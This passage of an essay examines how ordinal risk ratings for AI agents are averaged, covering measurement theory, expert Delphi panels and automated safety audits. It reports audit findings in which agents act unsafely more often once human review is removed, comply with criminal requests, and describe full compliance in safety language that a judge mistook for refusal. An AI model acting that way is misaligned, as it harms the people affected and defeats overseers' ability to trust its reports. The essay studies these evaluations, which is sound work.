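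Velleman and Wilkinson's main complaint is that, in practice, banning statistics by scale type "does not work", because banned statistics have often led to useful science. Hand accepts this for the early stage of research, when people are looking for patterns and anything may suggest one. Testing a claim is different, because a pattern that exists under only one arbitrary set of codes is unlikely to interest anyone. Hand jokes that someone with ordinal data and a free choice of averages will always find "some fascinating patterns". On this view, a hospital could reasonably use averages to decide which agents to examine first, but not to decide that X may run without an emergency stop.

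### Scores that define what they measure

Operationalism is a more radical reply to the argument. As Hand explains it, an operationalist holds that an attribute is whatever a specified procedure measures, with no further reality behind it. Representational theories of measurement instead start from relations among real things and assign numbers to reflect them. If "agent risk" is defined as the mean of four ratings coded 1, 2 and 3, someone who codes them 1, 2 and 6 is following a different procedure and so measuring a different attribute, and the requirement that a ranking survive recoding does not apply.

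Hand quotes a critic, Reinhard Niederée, who thought this approach suited bureaucrats who need plausible formal rules. Hand agrees that it is often unsuitable but defends it where people need a shared convention or where the resulting numbers predict other things well, and a hospital might want both the convention and the predictions.

The measurement theorist can accept the definition and still object that, under it, two schemes can rank X and Y in opposite orders without disagreeing, because each ranking describes only its own score. The hospital still can't tell from either ranking which system is more likely to hurt somebody. Mayo-Wilson makes the same point about psychologists who equate memory with the rate at which people recall items in an experiment. Differences in that rate matter only if they predict something else of interest, such as performance on other memory tasks.

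The most practical defence of averages is that a score is justified if it leads to good predictions or decisions. Velleman and Wilkinson quote the psychologist Louis Guttman, who wrote that "permission is not required in data analysis". Researchers should instead state a loss function, which specifies how bad each kind of error is, and choose the method that minimises the loss. For the hospital, the errors would include fitting expensive controls to a harmless Y and letting a dangerous X run without them.

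A measurement theorist has little reason to object, because good predictions would justify the codes. But someone has to show that the predictions are good, and a score that predicts well overall may still not settle a close case. One score might code every dimension as 1, 2 and 3, while another uses 1, 2 and 6 for autonomy and difficulty of undoing harm. The two scores might separate dangerous agents from safe ones equally well but rank X and Y differently. The hospital's record would then give no reason to prefer either ranking.

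### Error rates are a separate question

The dispute over averaging ordinal ratings is separate from the one about statistical tests, though people often confuse them. Williams (2021), in *Levels of measurement and statistical analyses*, explains that common tests make assumptions about how data and errors are distributed, and rarely about the type of scale. Averaging many ratings can bring scores closer to a bell curve, which may help meet a test's assumptions, but it does not make the steps between rating levels equal.

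Williams shows the difference with four people who rate their satisfaction with life, two of whom own pets. With the codes 1 to 4, the owners' mean is 2 points higher, and a t-test, which compares means, gives a p-value of 0.106. With the codes 0, 1, 1,000 and 1,002, the p-value falls below 0.001. The Mann-Whitney test, which uses only ranks, gives a p-value of 0.33 both times. A test can depend on the codes even if it assumes no particular distribution. For example, a permutation test compares the observed difference in means with the differences that arise when the data are shuffled between the groups.

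Velleman and Wilkinson mention 1966 simulations by Baker, Hardyck and Petrinovich suggesting that, for typical data, it hardly matters whether a scale is ordinal or interval. That finding concerns how statistical tests behave, and Williams warns that it doesn't always hold. If severe harms vary widely but all receive the top code, the ratings understate the worst cases, which can distort both estimates and error rates. Even a test with a perfect error rate could show that Y's mean code is higher than X's without showing that Y is riskier.

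### What happens when researchers change the codes

Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, provide the most extensive evidence on how much codes matter in practice. They reanalysed 73 economics papers that used ratings of life satisfaction or happiness, with 28,522 estimates of the relationship between those ratings and factors such as unemployment. For each estimate, they looked for a recoding that would reverse its sign and calculated how uneven the steps between codes had to be.

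Their measure of unevenness is the standard deviation of the steps divided by the largest value it could have. It is 0 if all steps are equal and 1 if a single step takes up the whole scale. On a three-level scale, the measure is the difference between the two steps divided by the distance from bottom to top, so the codes 1, 1.8 and 3 score 0.2.

To find out which values are realistic, they asked 1,127 people in Britain and the United States to place the eleven levels of a satisfaction scale along a line. The average unevenness was between about 0.15 and 0.20, depending on how they cleaned the data. Other methods gave broadly similar results, including one that compared people's ratings of their own height with their height in centimetres.

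About 60 per cent of the estimates can change sign if any order-preserving recoding is allowed, and about 25 per cent can if the steps are no more uneven than people's average use of the scale. Realistic recodings reversed almost none of the main findings that were statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. Ratings of trust, political preferences and attitudes to risk were about as vulnerable as ratings of well-being.

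Relative sizes were much less stable. On average across the studies, unemployment had two to five times the effect of a one-unit rise in log income under realistic codes, and one to ten times under any codes. This matters for agents because an average over dimensions depends on relative sizes, such as how much a step in autonomy counts relative to a step in reach.

By the same measure, OWASP's two highest-scoring agent examples swap places at an unevenness of only about 0.14. The order of X and Y is more stable. If low stays at 1 and high at 3 on every dimension, X cannot overtake Y until the unevenness exceeds one third.

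But people's use of a satisfaction scale may be a poor guide to the distances between harms, and a recoding that looks extreme for happiness may be ordinary for financial losses or deaths. For example, if each level of a three-level scale stood for a hundred times as much damage as the one below, the unevenness would be 0.98.

### Justify the codes or check them

The objections do not rule out the weaker conclusion that researchers who average ordinal ratings must either justify the numbers they assign to the categories or check that the ranking does not depend on those numbers. *Mathematization, Not Measurement* (2019), a critique of Stevens's scales, likewise argues that researchers should state what mathematical properties they assume their data have and defend those assumptions with evidence.

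In the discussion printed with Hand's paper, the statistician M. J. R. Healy describes codes that have such a defence. Doctors can judge a child's physical maturity from an X-ray of the wrist, where more than a dozen bones each pass through recognisable stages. Healy and Harvey Goldstein chose scores for the stages so that the scores for any one child's bones would agree as closely as possible. They had to add a constraint, because giving every stage the same score would produce perfect agreement. The method makes sense because all the bones plausibly reflect the child's maturity. An agent's autonomy and the reach of its mistakes have no such common source, so a hospital would need some other defence for its codes, such as evidence about the harm associated with each level.

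Checking is often easier. Hand describes a clinical trial that rated symptoms as none, mild, moderate or severe. An analyst can cover every possible recoding by fixing "none" at 0 and "severe" at 1 and moving the two middle codes between them. The hospital can do something similar by keeping low at 1 and high at 3 on each dimension and varying the codes for medium. X then ranks above Y exactly when

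medium autonomy + medium difficulty of undoing harm < medium reach + 1.

With every medium at 2, the left side is 4 and the right side is 3, so Y ranks higher. Changing only one of these codes cannot put X ahead. If medium reach stays at 2, the other two must add up to less than 3 for X to rank higher. That requires a watched agent to be closer in risk to one that needs approval for every action than to one that nobody watches, and partly reversible harm to be closer to fully reversible harm than to irreversible harm. At least one of the two must be much closer. The hospital's staff can discuss whether these conditions hold without mentioning codes.

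## Averaging over experts, automated judges and test runs

Averages over raters or test runs use a single scale, so nobody has to decide which level on one dimension matches which level on another. But the distances between the levels are still unknown.

### When the order of two means is safe

Suppose the hospital puts X and Y through 100 test runs each and rates the harm in every run as low, medium or high. X does low harm in 90 runs, medium harm in 2 and high harm in 8. Y does low harm in 60, medium harm in 38 and high harm in 2. With low coded as 1, medium as 2 and high as 3, X averages 1.18 and Y averages 1.42, so Y looks worse.

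The hospital can check whether this order depends on the codes by calculating the share of runs at or above each level.

| Harm in the run | X | Y | Y minus X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium or worse | 10% | 40% | +30 points |
| High | 8% | 2% | −6 points |

Let the codes be any a < b < c. Every run contributes at least a. A run that reaches medium adds the step from a to b, and a run that reaches high also adds the step from b to c. The mean is therefore

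a + (b − a) × (share at medium or worse) + (c − b) × (share at high),

and Y's mean minus X's is 0.30 × (b − a) − 0.06 × (c − b).

Recoding can change the sizes of the two steps, but both stay positive. If neither difference in the last column were negative and at least one were positive, Y would have the higher mean under every recoding. This condition is called stochastic dominance, and it means that the share of runs at or above each level is at least as large for Y as for X, and larger for at least one level. If the differences have opposite signs, a recoding that makes one step large enough will reverse the order. So the order of two means stays the same under every recoding exactly when one set of ratings dominates the other. The same proof works for any number of levels, with one row in the table for each level above the lowest.

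Neither system dominates here. X has the higher mean if the step from medium to high is more than five times the step from low to medium, so the hospital has to judge whether it is. If only one of X's ten worst runs had caused high harm and the other nine medium harm, Y would have dominated, and the hospital would not have needed to make that judgment.

Rare disasters make the problem worse. Suppose two risks are rated on a scale from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). The first has a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe and is otherwise negligible, while the second is certain to do minor harm (2). The second has the higher mean rating, 2.0 against 1.2. But if each level is ten times as bad as the one below, the levels should be coded 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000, and the first risk has the higher mean, about 501 against 10. The ranking reverses once each level is about 2.3 times as bad as the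 one below.

### Two rankings from one panel

The largest set of expert ratings of AI risks uses a five-level scale of this kind. Saeri and colleagues ran a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and see one another's answers and reasons between rounds. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts completed all of them. Each expert rated only the risks they claimed to know about, so the number of raters varied from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

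Each expert spread 100 points over the five levels to show how likely each level was between 2025 and 2030, first assuming that nobody adds AI-specific safeguards and then assuming that governments and companies adopt cost-effective ones. This records much more than choosing a single level such as "severe", because an expert can put most of the points on minor harm and still keep ten for catastrophe.

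The researchers then coded the levels 1 to 5 and took the mean, which they call "expected severity". In an example from MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*, a page of charts from the same research group, the points from negligible to catastrophic are 20, 30, 30, 15 and 5, which gives an expected severity of 2.55. Despite the similar name, this is not an "expected loss", because the codes don't measure the size of losses.

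These are the five risks with the highest means when nobody adds safeguards:

| Risk | Mean severity | Probability of catastrophe | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

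("Competitive dynamics" refers to companies or states that race one another and release unsafe systems as a result.)

Ranking by the probability of catastrophe instead of the mean changes the order. False information drops from fifth place to seventh or lower, because AI misalignment (about 17 per cent) and governance failure (about 14 per cent) both pass it. MIT's *Severity Rankings*, on the project's website, sorts the risks by probability of catastrophe by default, but readers can switch to the mean.

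The two published columns also allow a test for dominance, at least in one direction. With ratings coded from 1 to 5, the difference between two means is the sum of the differences in the shares rated minor or worse, substantial or worse, severe or worse, and catastrophic. Dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics have the same mean to two decimals, but the share of catastrophic ratings is 4.9 percentage points higher for dangerous capabilities. Competitive dynamics must offset nearly all of that difference across the three lower thresholds, so neither risk dominates the other.

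If both columns summarise the same average distribution, as the study's description implies, neither risk dominates the other in seven of the ten pairs among the five risks, even after allowing for rounding. The order within those seven pairs therefore depends on how the levels are coded. The other three pairs remain open: dangerous capabilities and weapons, weapons and power centralization, and competitive dynamics and false information. Settling them would require the shares at every level, which anyone can calculate from the study's public data.

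A modest recoding of the ratings can change the order of the risks. Power centralization would overtake competitive dynamics if the step from severe to catastrophic were about two and a half times as large as the other steps. The rubric for financial loss sets the minimum at $100 million for severe and $100 billion for catastrophic, a thousandfold increase.

The intervals for the probability of catastrophe overlap for every pair in the table, so even the ranking by that probability, which needs no codes, does not firmly separate the top five. A gap of 0.02 between two means deserves little weight under any coding.

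The safeguards also seem to do less good when judged by mean severity than by the probability of catastrophe. According to the panel, cost-effective measures would lower mean severity by similar amounts for all the risks, between 0.36 and 0.53 of a level. But they would cut the probability of catastrophe from about 17 per cent to 7 for competitive dynamics, and from 21 per cent to 12 for weapons and cyberattacks.

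Only a few of the 24 risks concern agents directly. Misalignment covers systems that pursue goals in conflict with people's, and multi-agent risks cover collusion and cascading failures among interacting systems. Dangerous capabilities include a system's ability to spread copies of itself, along with abilities that matter mainly when people misuse them. Loss of human agency partly concerns the delegation of important decisions. The experts rated each of these as a category of risk over five years, so the hospital couldn't use the results to compare X with Y.

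### Transcripts rated by a model

Automated audits rate particular systems. Typically, one AI model sets up a situation and plays the user, the audited system responds, and a judge model rates the transcript. In Anthropic's open-source tool Petri, an auditor model invents scenarios, simulates the results of tool use and holds long conversations with the audited system. *ANCHOR* (Song and Qi, 2026) audits how agents that work through a computer's command line respond to users with criminal aims.

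The ANCHOR judge gives each run in which the agent complied two scores from 0 to 100. One, h, measures how much the agent helped with the harmful task. The other, c, measures how large a harm its output could enable. If r is the share of runs in which the agent refused, the reported score is

(1 − r) × (mean h + mean c) / 2.

The scores for c run from 0 to 100 but come from a rubric with only seven levels. The judge's instructions put 0 at a loss of a few thousand dollars at most and 100 at hundreds of millions of dollars or thousands of deaths. The scale covers a roughly hundred-thousandfold range of dollar losses, so equal steps in the score cannot all be equal steps in dollars. The anchors are also unsettled, because Song and Qi elsewhere interpret scores of 40 to 55 as losses of hundreds of millions to billions of dollars. A ten-point difference between two agents' mean c is therefore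 hard to interpret.

The formula can also give nearly the same score to different patterns of behaviour. Song and Qi used it to score several versions of a Petri audit of Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025. In one version, the model refused in 78.6 per cent of runs and scored 13.0. In another, with different tasks and a stronger auditor, it refused in 82.6 per cent and scored 12.9. Dividing each score by the share of runs without a refusal gives an average for those runs alone of about 61 in the first version and 74 in the second. The model complied less often in the second version, but its compliance was worse on average.

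A small audit may miss the worst behaviour. ANCHOR's long audits used 30 tasks per model. If an agent causes a disaster in one run out of a hundred, there is about a 74 per cent chance that 30 independent runs will include no disaster. The mean and any other summary of those runs would then look fine.

Song and Qi also publish the distribution of scores for c. In the toughest audits, the three closed models tested scored above 70 in 78 to 83 per cent of the runs in which they complied. Readers can use these figures to check for dominance between models, which they could not do with the means alone.

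Shang, Androna and colleagues (2026) avoid averaging codes in *AURA-Eval*, which is unrelated to Satta Chiris and Mishra's AURA. They cut off 157 recorded agent sessions at a risky decision and varied one feature at a time, such as whether anyone could review an action before it took effect, to produce 1,249 test items. Twenty models wrote the next thought and action for each item, and three judge models voted on whether the action was safe.

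The strongest models acted unsafely in 5.4 to 7.4 per cent of items when an agent could carry out the request safely, and in 26.8 to 40.0 per cent when no safe way existed. Of 86 cases in which a model had acted safely in the original version, 45 became unsafe when the chance of review was removed.

Recoding cannot reverse a comparison of these shares. A scale with two levels has only one step, so the system with the larger unsafe share has the higher mean whatever the codes. However, all unsafe actions count the same. An unsafe shutdown adds one to the count whether the computer is running video-editing software, as in one of the original sessions, or an intensive-care monitor, as in a variation of that session.

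### Whether raters use the levels alike

Dominance protects a ranking against changes in the codes, but only if raters mean the same thing by "severe". Shang and colleagues tested a similar assumption by having three people label each of 243 samples. For 84 samples, they judged whether an action was safe. For another 82, they judged how far the agent's written reasoning recognised the risk, on four ordered levels: it ignores the risk, mentions the risky element only as a fact, treats it as a reason for concern, or spells out what could go wrong.

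The annotators' agreement was 89 per cent on safety but only 64 per cent on the ordered levels. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.76 for safety and 0.51 for the levels. Researchers commonly want at least 0.667 before drawing even tentative conclusions. Having more options does not seem to fully explain the lower agreement on the levels, because the annotators reached an alpha of 0.73 when they sorted actions into six unordered types, such as asking for confirmation or refusing.

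Judge models had similar trouble. When five of them rated the same samples, no single label got the most votes in 16 of 82 cases on the ordered scale, compared with 1 of 77 for the type of action and none for safety. Shang and colleagues therefore use the ordered levels only for diagnosis and base their main results on the other labels.

They also leave items without a majority out of those results, which throws away information when the scale is ordered. If three judges choose the second, third and fourth levels, no level has a majority, but the median rating is the third level. The discarded items are likely to be the ambiguous ones, so the remaining items may make the judges look more certain than they were.

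A judge may also favour models from its own company. When Shang and colleagues replaced each judge that came from the same company as the model under test, the share of safe actions changed by at most 2.0 points. ANCHOR uses a single judge model for all its scores, so if that judge generally scores high, it would raise every system's score and might leave their order intact. But an error that depends on how an agent writes would not affect every system equally. For example, the ANCHOR judge counted two runs as refusals because the agent had described its work in the language of safety, and only a manual check found that it had fully complied.

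The problem is harder for the Delphi panel because different experts rated different risks. Dangerous capabilities were rated by 120 experts and competitive dynamics by 68. If one group tends to expect more severe harm from any risk, the risk it rated gets a higher mean even if the two risks are equally bad. Using ratings only from experts who rated both risks would remove this effect but shrink the sample.

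The experts may also have had different harms in mind. MIT FutureTech reports that the experts were to use the highest applicable level if a risk could cause several types of harm. One expert might therefore put points on "catastrophic" because of deaths and another because of a global loss of privacy. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that the experts disagreed most about how much probability to put on the extreme levels. This disagreement matters because the codes for those levels are also the most likely to decide a ranking.

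### Medians, shares and ordinal models

If means depend on unknown distances, the hospital could summarise its test runs in some other way. The alternatives disagree about X and Y.

| Summary of the 100 runs | X | Y | Worse system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean with codes 1, 2, 3 | 1.18 | 1.42 | Y |
| Mean with codes 1, 2, 10 | 1.74 | 1.56 | X |
| Median | Low | Low | Tie |
| Share at medium or worse | 10% | 40% | Y |
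| Share at high | 8% | 2% | X |

Recoding the categories doesn't change which one is the median, but the median can't separate the two systems here, because more than half the runs of each did low harm. X's median would still be low if X did high harm in 49 runs out of 100 and low harm in the rest. Medians also produce many ties. When Saeri and colleagues used them to summarise how vulnerable different groups are, AI users and members of the public received a 4 or a 5 on almost all of the 24 risks. Those medians support the claim that these groups are highly exposed, but they would be nearly useless for ranking the risks.

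Shares above a named level are more informative, and people can understand them without knowing any codes. The hospital's board can act on "X did high harm in 8 per cent of runs". Choosing the level is difficult, since X is worse at one cut-off and Y at the other. Dominance means that the ranking is the same at every cut-off.

The wording of a threshold matters too. Saeri and colleagues originally set the threshold for catastrophic financial loss at $10 billion, then raised it to $100 billion after a pilot test, partly because some harms already exceed $10 billion a year. They warn that small changes like this could move individual risks across the 10 per cent line they use in their headline result. Still, readers can examine and dispute a threshold's wording, which is harder to do with a numeric code such as 4. An organisation can also report the share at every level, which takes four numbers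 on a five-level scale, so that readers can make the comparison they care about.

Statisticians often recommend ordinal regression, which models the share of ratings at each level directly, without assigning numbers to the levels. In the common proportional-odds version, switching from X to Y multiplies the odds of a rating at or above any given level by the same factor. Such a model can also allow for raters who place the boundaries between levels differently, which would help with panels like the Delphi one.

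But a single factor above 1 raises the share at every level, so the model assumes that one system dominates the other. That assumption fails for X and Y, because the odds of medium harm or worse are six times as high for Y as for X, while the odds of high harm are only about a quarter as high.

A more flexible model places runs on a hidden continuous scale of harm and gives each system its own average and spread. If the runs follow a bell curve on that scale, fitting the model to these results puts X's average far below Y's but makes its spread about fifteen times as wide. The model needs no numerical codes for the ratings, but whether X is safer still depends on what distances on the hidden scale represent. If the scale is the logarithm of the damage, X has the higher expected damage despite its lower average, because its spread is so much wider.

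### Comparisons that run in a circle

The Mann-Whitney rank test measures how often a randomly chosen run of one system is worse than a randomly chosen run of the other. Y is worse than X in about 36 per cent of such pairs, X is worse than Y in 9 per cent, and the rest are ties. By this measure Y is worse under every recoding, even though neither system dominates. Recoding doesn't change the result because the test ignores how much worse one run is than another, so a catastrophe compared with a minor harm counts the same as a minor harm compared with a negligible one.

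With three or more systems, the method may fail to produce a ranking at all. Suppose the hospital tests three other agents on the five-level scale, with ten runs each:

- P does substantial harm in all ten.
- Q does minor harm in six and catastrophic harm in four.
- R does negligible harm in four and severe harm in six.

P is worse than Q in 60 per cent of pairs, Q is worse than R in 64 per cent, and R is worse than P in 60 per cent, so the hospital cannot rank them from these comparisons. Averaging would give an order under any set of codes, because means cannot form a cycle. With codes of 1 to 5, Q is worst with a mean of 3.2, followed by P at 3.0 and R at 2.8.

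The statistician Thomas Lumley discusses such circles in a lecture, *Laws and Orders*. Bradley Efron invented dice with this property in the 1970s. In a set of three, each die can beat the next, and the last beat the first, with probability 5/9. The Mann-Whitney test compares groups in the same way, so no ordering of distributions is always consistent with its results. With the Kruskal-Wallis test, which extends it to several groups, the order of two groups can also depend on the size of a third group's sample. In one of Lumley's examples, die A ranks above die B when the sample from die C is small, ties with B when C's sample is about twice as large as theirs, and ranks below B when it is four times as large. In an audit, the order of two agents could therefore depend on how often the auditors tested a third.

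How often this would happen with real agents is debatable. Lumley reports that Frank Harrell, a statistician who favours ordinal methods, considers such failures less plausible and less important than Lumley does. Circles cannot arise if the systems can be ordered so that each dominates the next, and there is sometimes good reason to expect this. Lumley thinks dominance is a reasonable assumption when an experiment compares an insecticide with no insecticide, but less so when it compares two treatments that each have benefits and side effects. For example, a new antibiotic might cure more patients but also poison more of them. By analogy, dominance might well hold between versions of the same agent with and without a spending limit, but it need not hold between two agents as different as X and Y.

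Lumley then draws a more general conclusion about methods that can compare any two distributions of ratings, never rank A above B, B above C and C above A, and do not let tiny changes in the shares overturn a clear preference. A theorem by the economist Gérard Debreu shows that any such method is equivalent to assigning each distribution a single number and ranking by that number. The theorem applies directly to a scale with five levels, where a distribution is five shares that add up to one. It does not cover some orderings, such as ranking by the lower quartile and using the upper quartile to break ties, but Lumley regards that one as useless for a statistical test because the slightest difference in the lower quartile overrides everything else.

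A hospital that avoids assigning numerical codes to the ratings still ends up with a numerical summary if its ranking is consistent and usable. That summary could be the share of high-harm runs instead of a mean. A mean of codes requires stronger assumptions about rational choice, such as those of the statistician Leonard Savage, under which a consistent decision-maker acts as if each outcome had a numerical value. On that view, the hospital can't avoid codes, and the useful question is where they come from.

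*Laws and Orders* describes one good source of numbers for ordinal levels. A common health survey asks people to rate their own health on five levels, from excellent to poor. The biostatistician Paula Diehr and her co-workers replaced the usual codes of 5 to 1 with numbers based on how likely people at each level were to be alive and in good health later. The equivalent for test runs would be a record of how harm at each level had later affected patients.

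Without such a record, the hospital can try a range of codes. Lumley thinks analysts probably should, but if the codes give different results, someone still has to choose, often someone other than the analyst. In medicine, he would ideally leave the choice to the patient. For X and Y, the people who bear the harm would have to decide whether one run going from medium to high harm is worse than five runs going from low to medium.

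## Averaging over dimensions: when one rating may offset another

Comparing one run that goes from medium to high harm with five that go from low to medium at least involves amounts of the same thing. Averaging over dimensions requires harder comparisons, such as deciding how much extra reach is as bad as losing the chance to undo a mistake.

### What compensation means

Compensation occurs when good ratings on some dimensions offset a bad rating on another. You can test whether a scoring rule allows it by making one of a system's ratings worse and checking whether improvements on other dimensions can restore the original score.

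Suppose the hospital lets X delete old scans in every department, which raises X's reach from medium to high. At the same time, engineers make some deleted scans recoverable, which lowers the difficulty of undoing harm from high to medium. X's ratings change from (3, 3, 2, 1) to (3, 2, 3, 1), and the mean stays at 2.25.

With equal weights, a one-level increase in reach always cancels a one-level decrease in the difficulty of reversing the harm. This holds whether reach grows from one user to a department or from a department to the public, and whether the harm goes from irreversible to partly reversible or from partly to fully reversible. The hospital's rubric has eight steps between neighbouring levels, two on each dimension, and the plain mean matches the hospital's own judgement only if the hospital considers all eight equally bad. Unequal weights change how many levels on one dimension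 offset one level on another, but that number is still the same all along the scale.

In a weighted sum, lower ratings on some dimensions can fully offset a higher rating on another, unless they reach the ends of their scales first. The maximum rule allows no such compensation, because a system with one high rating stays at high whatever its other ratings are. The geometric mean, which multiplies n codes and takes the nth root, is a common compromise. The JRC, the European Commission's research centre, describes a disaster risk index that uses it to combine two categories of vulnerability.

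The geometric mean limits how much a good rating can offset a bad one if higher codes are better. Suppose an agent has two safety ratings of 2, and one falls to 1. The other would have to rise to 4 to keep the geometric mean at 2, but the scale stops at 3. With an ordinary mean, a rise to 3 would be enough. On the hospital's scale, where higher codes are worse, the effect is the opposite. A low and a high rating have a geometric mean of about 1.73, which is below medium, so the good rating more than offsets the bad one. To limit this offsetting, the hospital would have to code safety instead of risk before taking the geometric mean.

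The geometric mean ranks systems in the same order as a sum of the logarithms of their codes. Bouyssou and Pirlot point out in *Conjoint Measurement Tools for MCDM*, an introduction to methods for decisions with multiple criteria, that taking exponentials turns a sum into a product without changing the order. If low, medium and high are coded 1, 2 and 3, the geometric mean therefore ranks systems exactly as a sum of the codes 0, 0.69 and 1.10 would. Those codes make the step from low to medium about 1.7 times as large as the step from medium to high, and few people would choose that spacing for harm.

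How much the choice of formula matters depends on the data. A JRC audit of the disaster index, INFORM Risk, found that its scores and risk categories were robust to some changes to the formulas and weights. Y also ranks above X under both means (its geometric mean is about 2.45, and X's is about 2.06), because Y dominates X as long as all four dimensions share one scale. The formula matters more if the hospital doubts that the dimensions share a scale, or that they can offset one another at all.

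### Getting codes from trade-offs

Additive conjoint measurement is the strongest answer to the argument, sometimes made by critics of averaging, that ordinal data can never support a sum. Debreu published the theory in 1960, and the psychologist R. Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey developed it independently in 1964. In this theory, the levels of a single dimension carry only order, and the extra information comes from ordering combinations of levels on two or more dimensions.

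Suppose the hospital describes an agent's mistakes by how many patients they affect and how long staff need to fix them. Staff first consider a mistake that affects 10 patients and takes an hour to fix. They say it would have to take a day to fix to be as bad as one that affects 100 patients and takes an hour. They then say that a mistake that affects 10 patients and takes a week to fix would be as bad as one that affects 100 patients and takes a day.

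The steps from an hour to a day and from a day to a week each offset the same change, from 10 patients to 100. The two steps are therefore equal, and staff can code an hour, a day and a week as 0, 1 and 2. They can space the numbers of patients in the same way. If 600 patients for an hour are as bad as 100 for a day, then 10, 100 and 600 patients also get 0, 1 and 2. The table shows the sums, with the codes in brackets.

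| Patients affected | 1 hour (0) | 1 day (1) | 1 week (2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (0) | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 100 (1) | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 600 (2) | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Staff said only which of two mistakes was worse, or that they were equally bad. They didn't have to say how much worse. If their answers meet certain conditions, they still give an interval scale for each dimension, with a common unit. The hospital may multiply both sets of codes by the same positive number and add any constant to either set, but no other recoding fits the answers.

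One condition is *preferential independence*, which means that ratings two systems share must not affect which of them ranks higher. If a mistake affecting 600 patients is worse than one affecting 100 when both last an hour, it must also be worse when both last a week. There must also be enough intermediate values to find exact matches, and repeated smaller steps must be able to add up to any difference, however large.

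With two dimensions, adding the ratings requires more than independence. The table gives a sum of 3 both to 600 patients for a day and to 100 patients for a week, so staff must find these equally bad, but their earlier answers do not guarantee that they will. This further requirement, the Thomsen condition, is one of several *cancellation conditions*, so named because adding up the comparisons makes terms cancel. Bouyssou and Pirlot explain that it is unnecessary when three or more dimensions matter, because independence must then hold for every group of dimensions, which is a much stronger requirement.

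A rubric with three levels rarely allows exact matches, and the theory's guarantees are then weaker. Bouyssou and Pirlot constructed the following order, shown here with levels of autonomy and difficulty in place of their letters. It ranks the combinations from 1 (riskiest) to 9 (safest).

| Autonomy | Low difficulty of undoing harm | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 9 | 7 | 6 |
| Medium | 8 | 5 | 2 |
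| High | 4 | 3 | 1 |

More autonomy is always worse here, whatever the difficulty, and more difficulty is always worse, whatever the autonomy. Still, no codes can reproduce the order by addition. Write A for the code for autonomy and D for the code for difficulty. Combinations 4, 5 and 6 require

A(high) + D(low) > A(medium) + D(medium) > A(low) + D(high).

But combination 7 is riskier than 8, and 2 is riskier than 3:

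A(low) + D(medium) > A(medium) + D(low)

A(medium) + D(high) > A(high) + D(medium)

Adding the last two lines and cancelling the terms that appear on both sides gives A(low) + D(high) > A(high) + D(low), which contradicts the first line.

Even when a sum fits, a small table may barely restrict the codes. Another of Bouyssou and Pirlot's examples ranks all six combinations of three levels on one dimension and two on another. If the other codes are held at the values they give, the code for the middle level can lie anywhere from one sixth to five sixths of the way between the bottom and the top. *Unique Finite Conjoint Measurement* studies when a finite set of comparisons determines the codes up to a change of unit and starting point.

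The hospital can use linear programming to check whether a sum of codes fits its staff's judgments. Each comparison that staff make between two combinations becomes an inequality between sums of unknown codes, and the program finds whether any codes satisfy all the inequalities. If none do, staff must reconsider an answer or stop adding the codes. If many do, the hospital can check whether all of them put X and Y in the same order. The codes would then have a real basis in what staff judge to be bad, but not in what agents have done.

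### When dimensions interact

Bouyssou and Pirlot call independence an almost universally accepted assumption in decisions with several criteria, but warn that cases where it fails are easy to find. Many gourmets prefer red wine with beef and white wine with fish, so nobody can score the wine without knowing the dish. Autonomy and reversibility may depend on each other in the same way. A person's approval matters far more when staff can undo none of an agent's actions than when they can undo all of them.

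In the extreme case, the hospital considers an approved and an unwatched agent equally risky when every action is fully reversible, but considers the unwatched one riskier when actions are irreversible. No positive weight on autonomy fits both judgements, because the step in autonomy would have to add nothing in the first case and something in the second.

This example depends on an exact tie. If autonomy made even a slight difference to the risk of the reversible agents, a sum could fit the order of all four. An example that also varies reach is more robust. It has four versions of X, all with fixed rules. Two move old scans to an archive from which staff can restore everything, and two delete them permanently. In each pair, one version works unsupervised in a single department, and the other works across the whole hospital but needs approval for every action.

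| | Unwatched, one department | Approved, whole hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Archives scans | (3, 1, 2, 1) | (1, 1, 3, 1) |
| Deletes scans | (3, 3, 2, 1) | (1, 3, 3, 1) |

With the archive, nothing is lost, so the hospital worries mainly about how many departments each clean-up interrupts and considers the hospital-wide version riskier. With deletion, it worries most about losing scans without anyone noticing, so it considers the unwatched version, which is X, riskier.

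No set of weights fits both judgements. The ratings for difficulty and for the rules are the same within each row, so they cancel, leaving only the weight of autonomy, *a*, and the weight of reach, *r*. The judgement about archives requires a + 3r > 3a + 2r, or r > 2a. The judgement about deletion requires 3a + 2r > a + 3r, or 2a > r. Recoding the levels doesn't help, since the step in autonomy would have to be both smaller and larger than the step in reach. A geometric mean fails for the same reason.

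A formula that combines products and sums can fit such judgements. Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, score AI agents at financial institutions by

0.6 × (impact × autonomy) + 0.4 × tools,

where impact runs from 1 to 10, autonomy from 1 to 5, and the tool score, which depends on how many tools an agent has and how dangerous they are, up to 20. Take one agent with autonomy 5 and a tool score of 4, and another with autonomy 2 and a tool score of 16. If both have an impact of 2, they score 7.6 and 8.8, so the agent with more tools ranks higher. If both have an impact of 10, they score 31.6 and 18.4, and the more autonomous agent ranks higher. No weighted sum of the three ratings could produce this reversal.

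Narayanan and Nagaraj wanted to stop a long list of harmless tools from dominating the score. Their test case is an agent that has 60 tools but only reads and indexes documents. Multiplying impact by autonomy and adding an uncapped tool score would give it 32 points, close to the scores of much more dangerous agents. Their formula, in which tools can add at most 8 points, gives it 9.2. That puts it in the lowest of three tiers, since the middle tier starts at 15.2.

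But the product also lets a low rating strongly offset a high one. An agent with an impact of 9 and an autonomy of 1, meaning that a person approves every action, scores at most 13.4 even with the highest tool score, so it falls in the lowest tier however careless the approver is. The impact and autonomy ratings also overlap, because the definition of an impact of 10 includes the absence of human confirmation.

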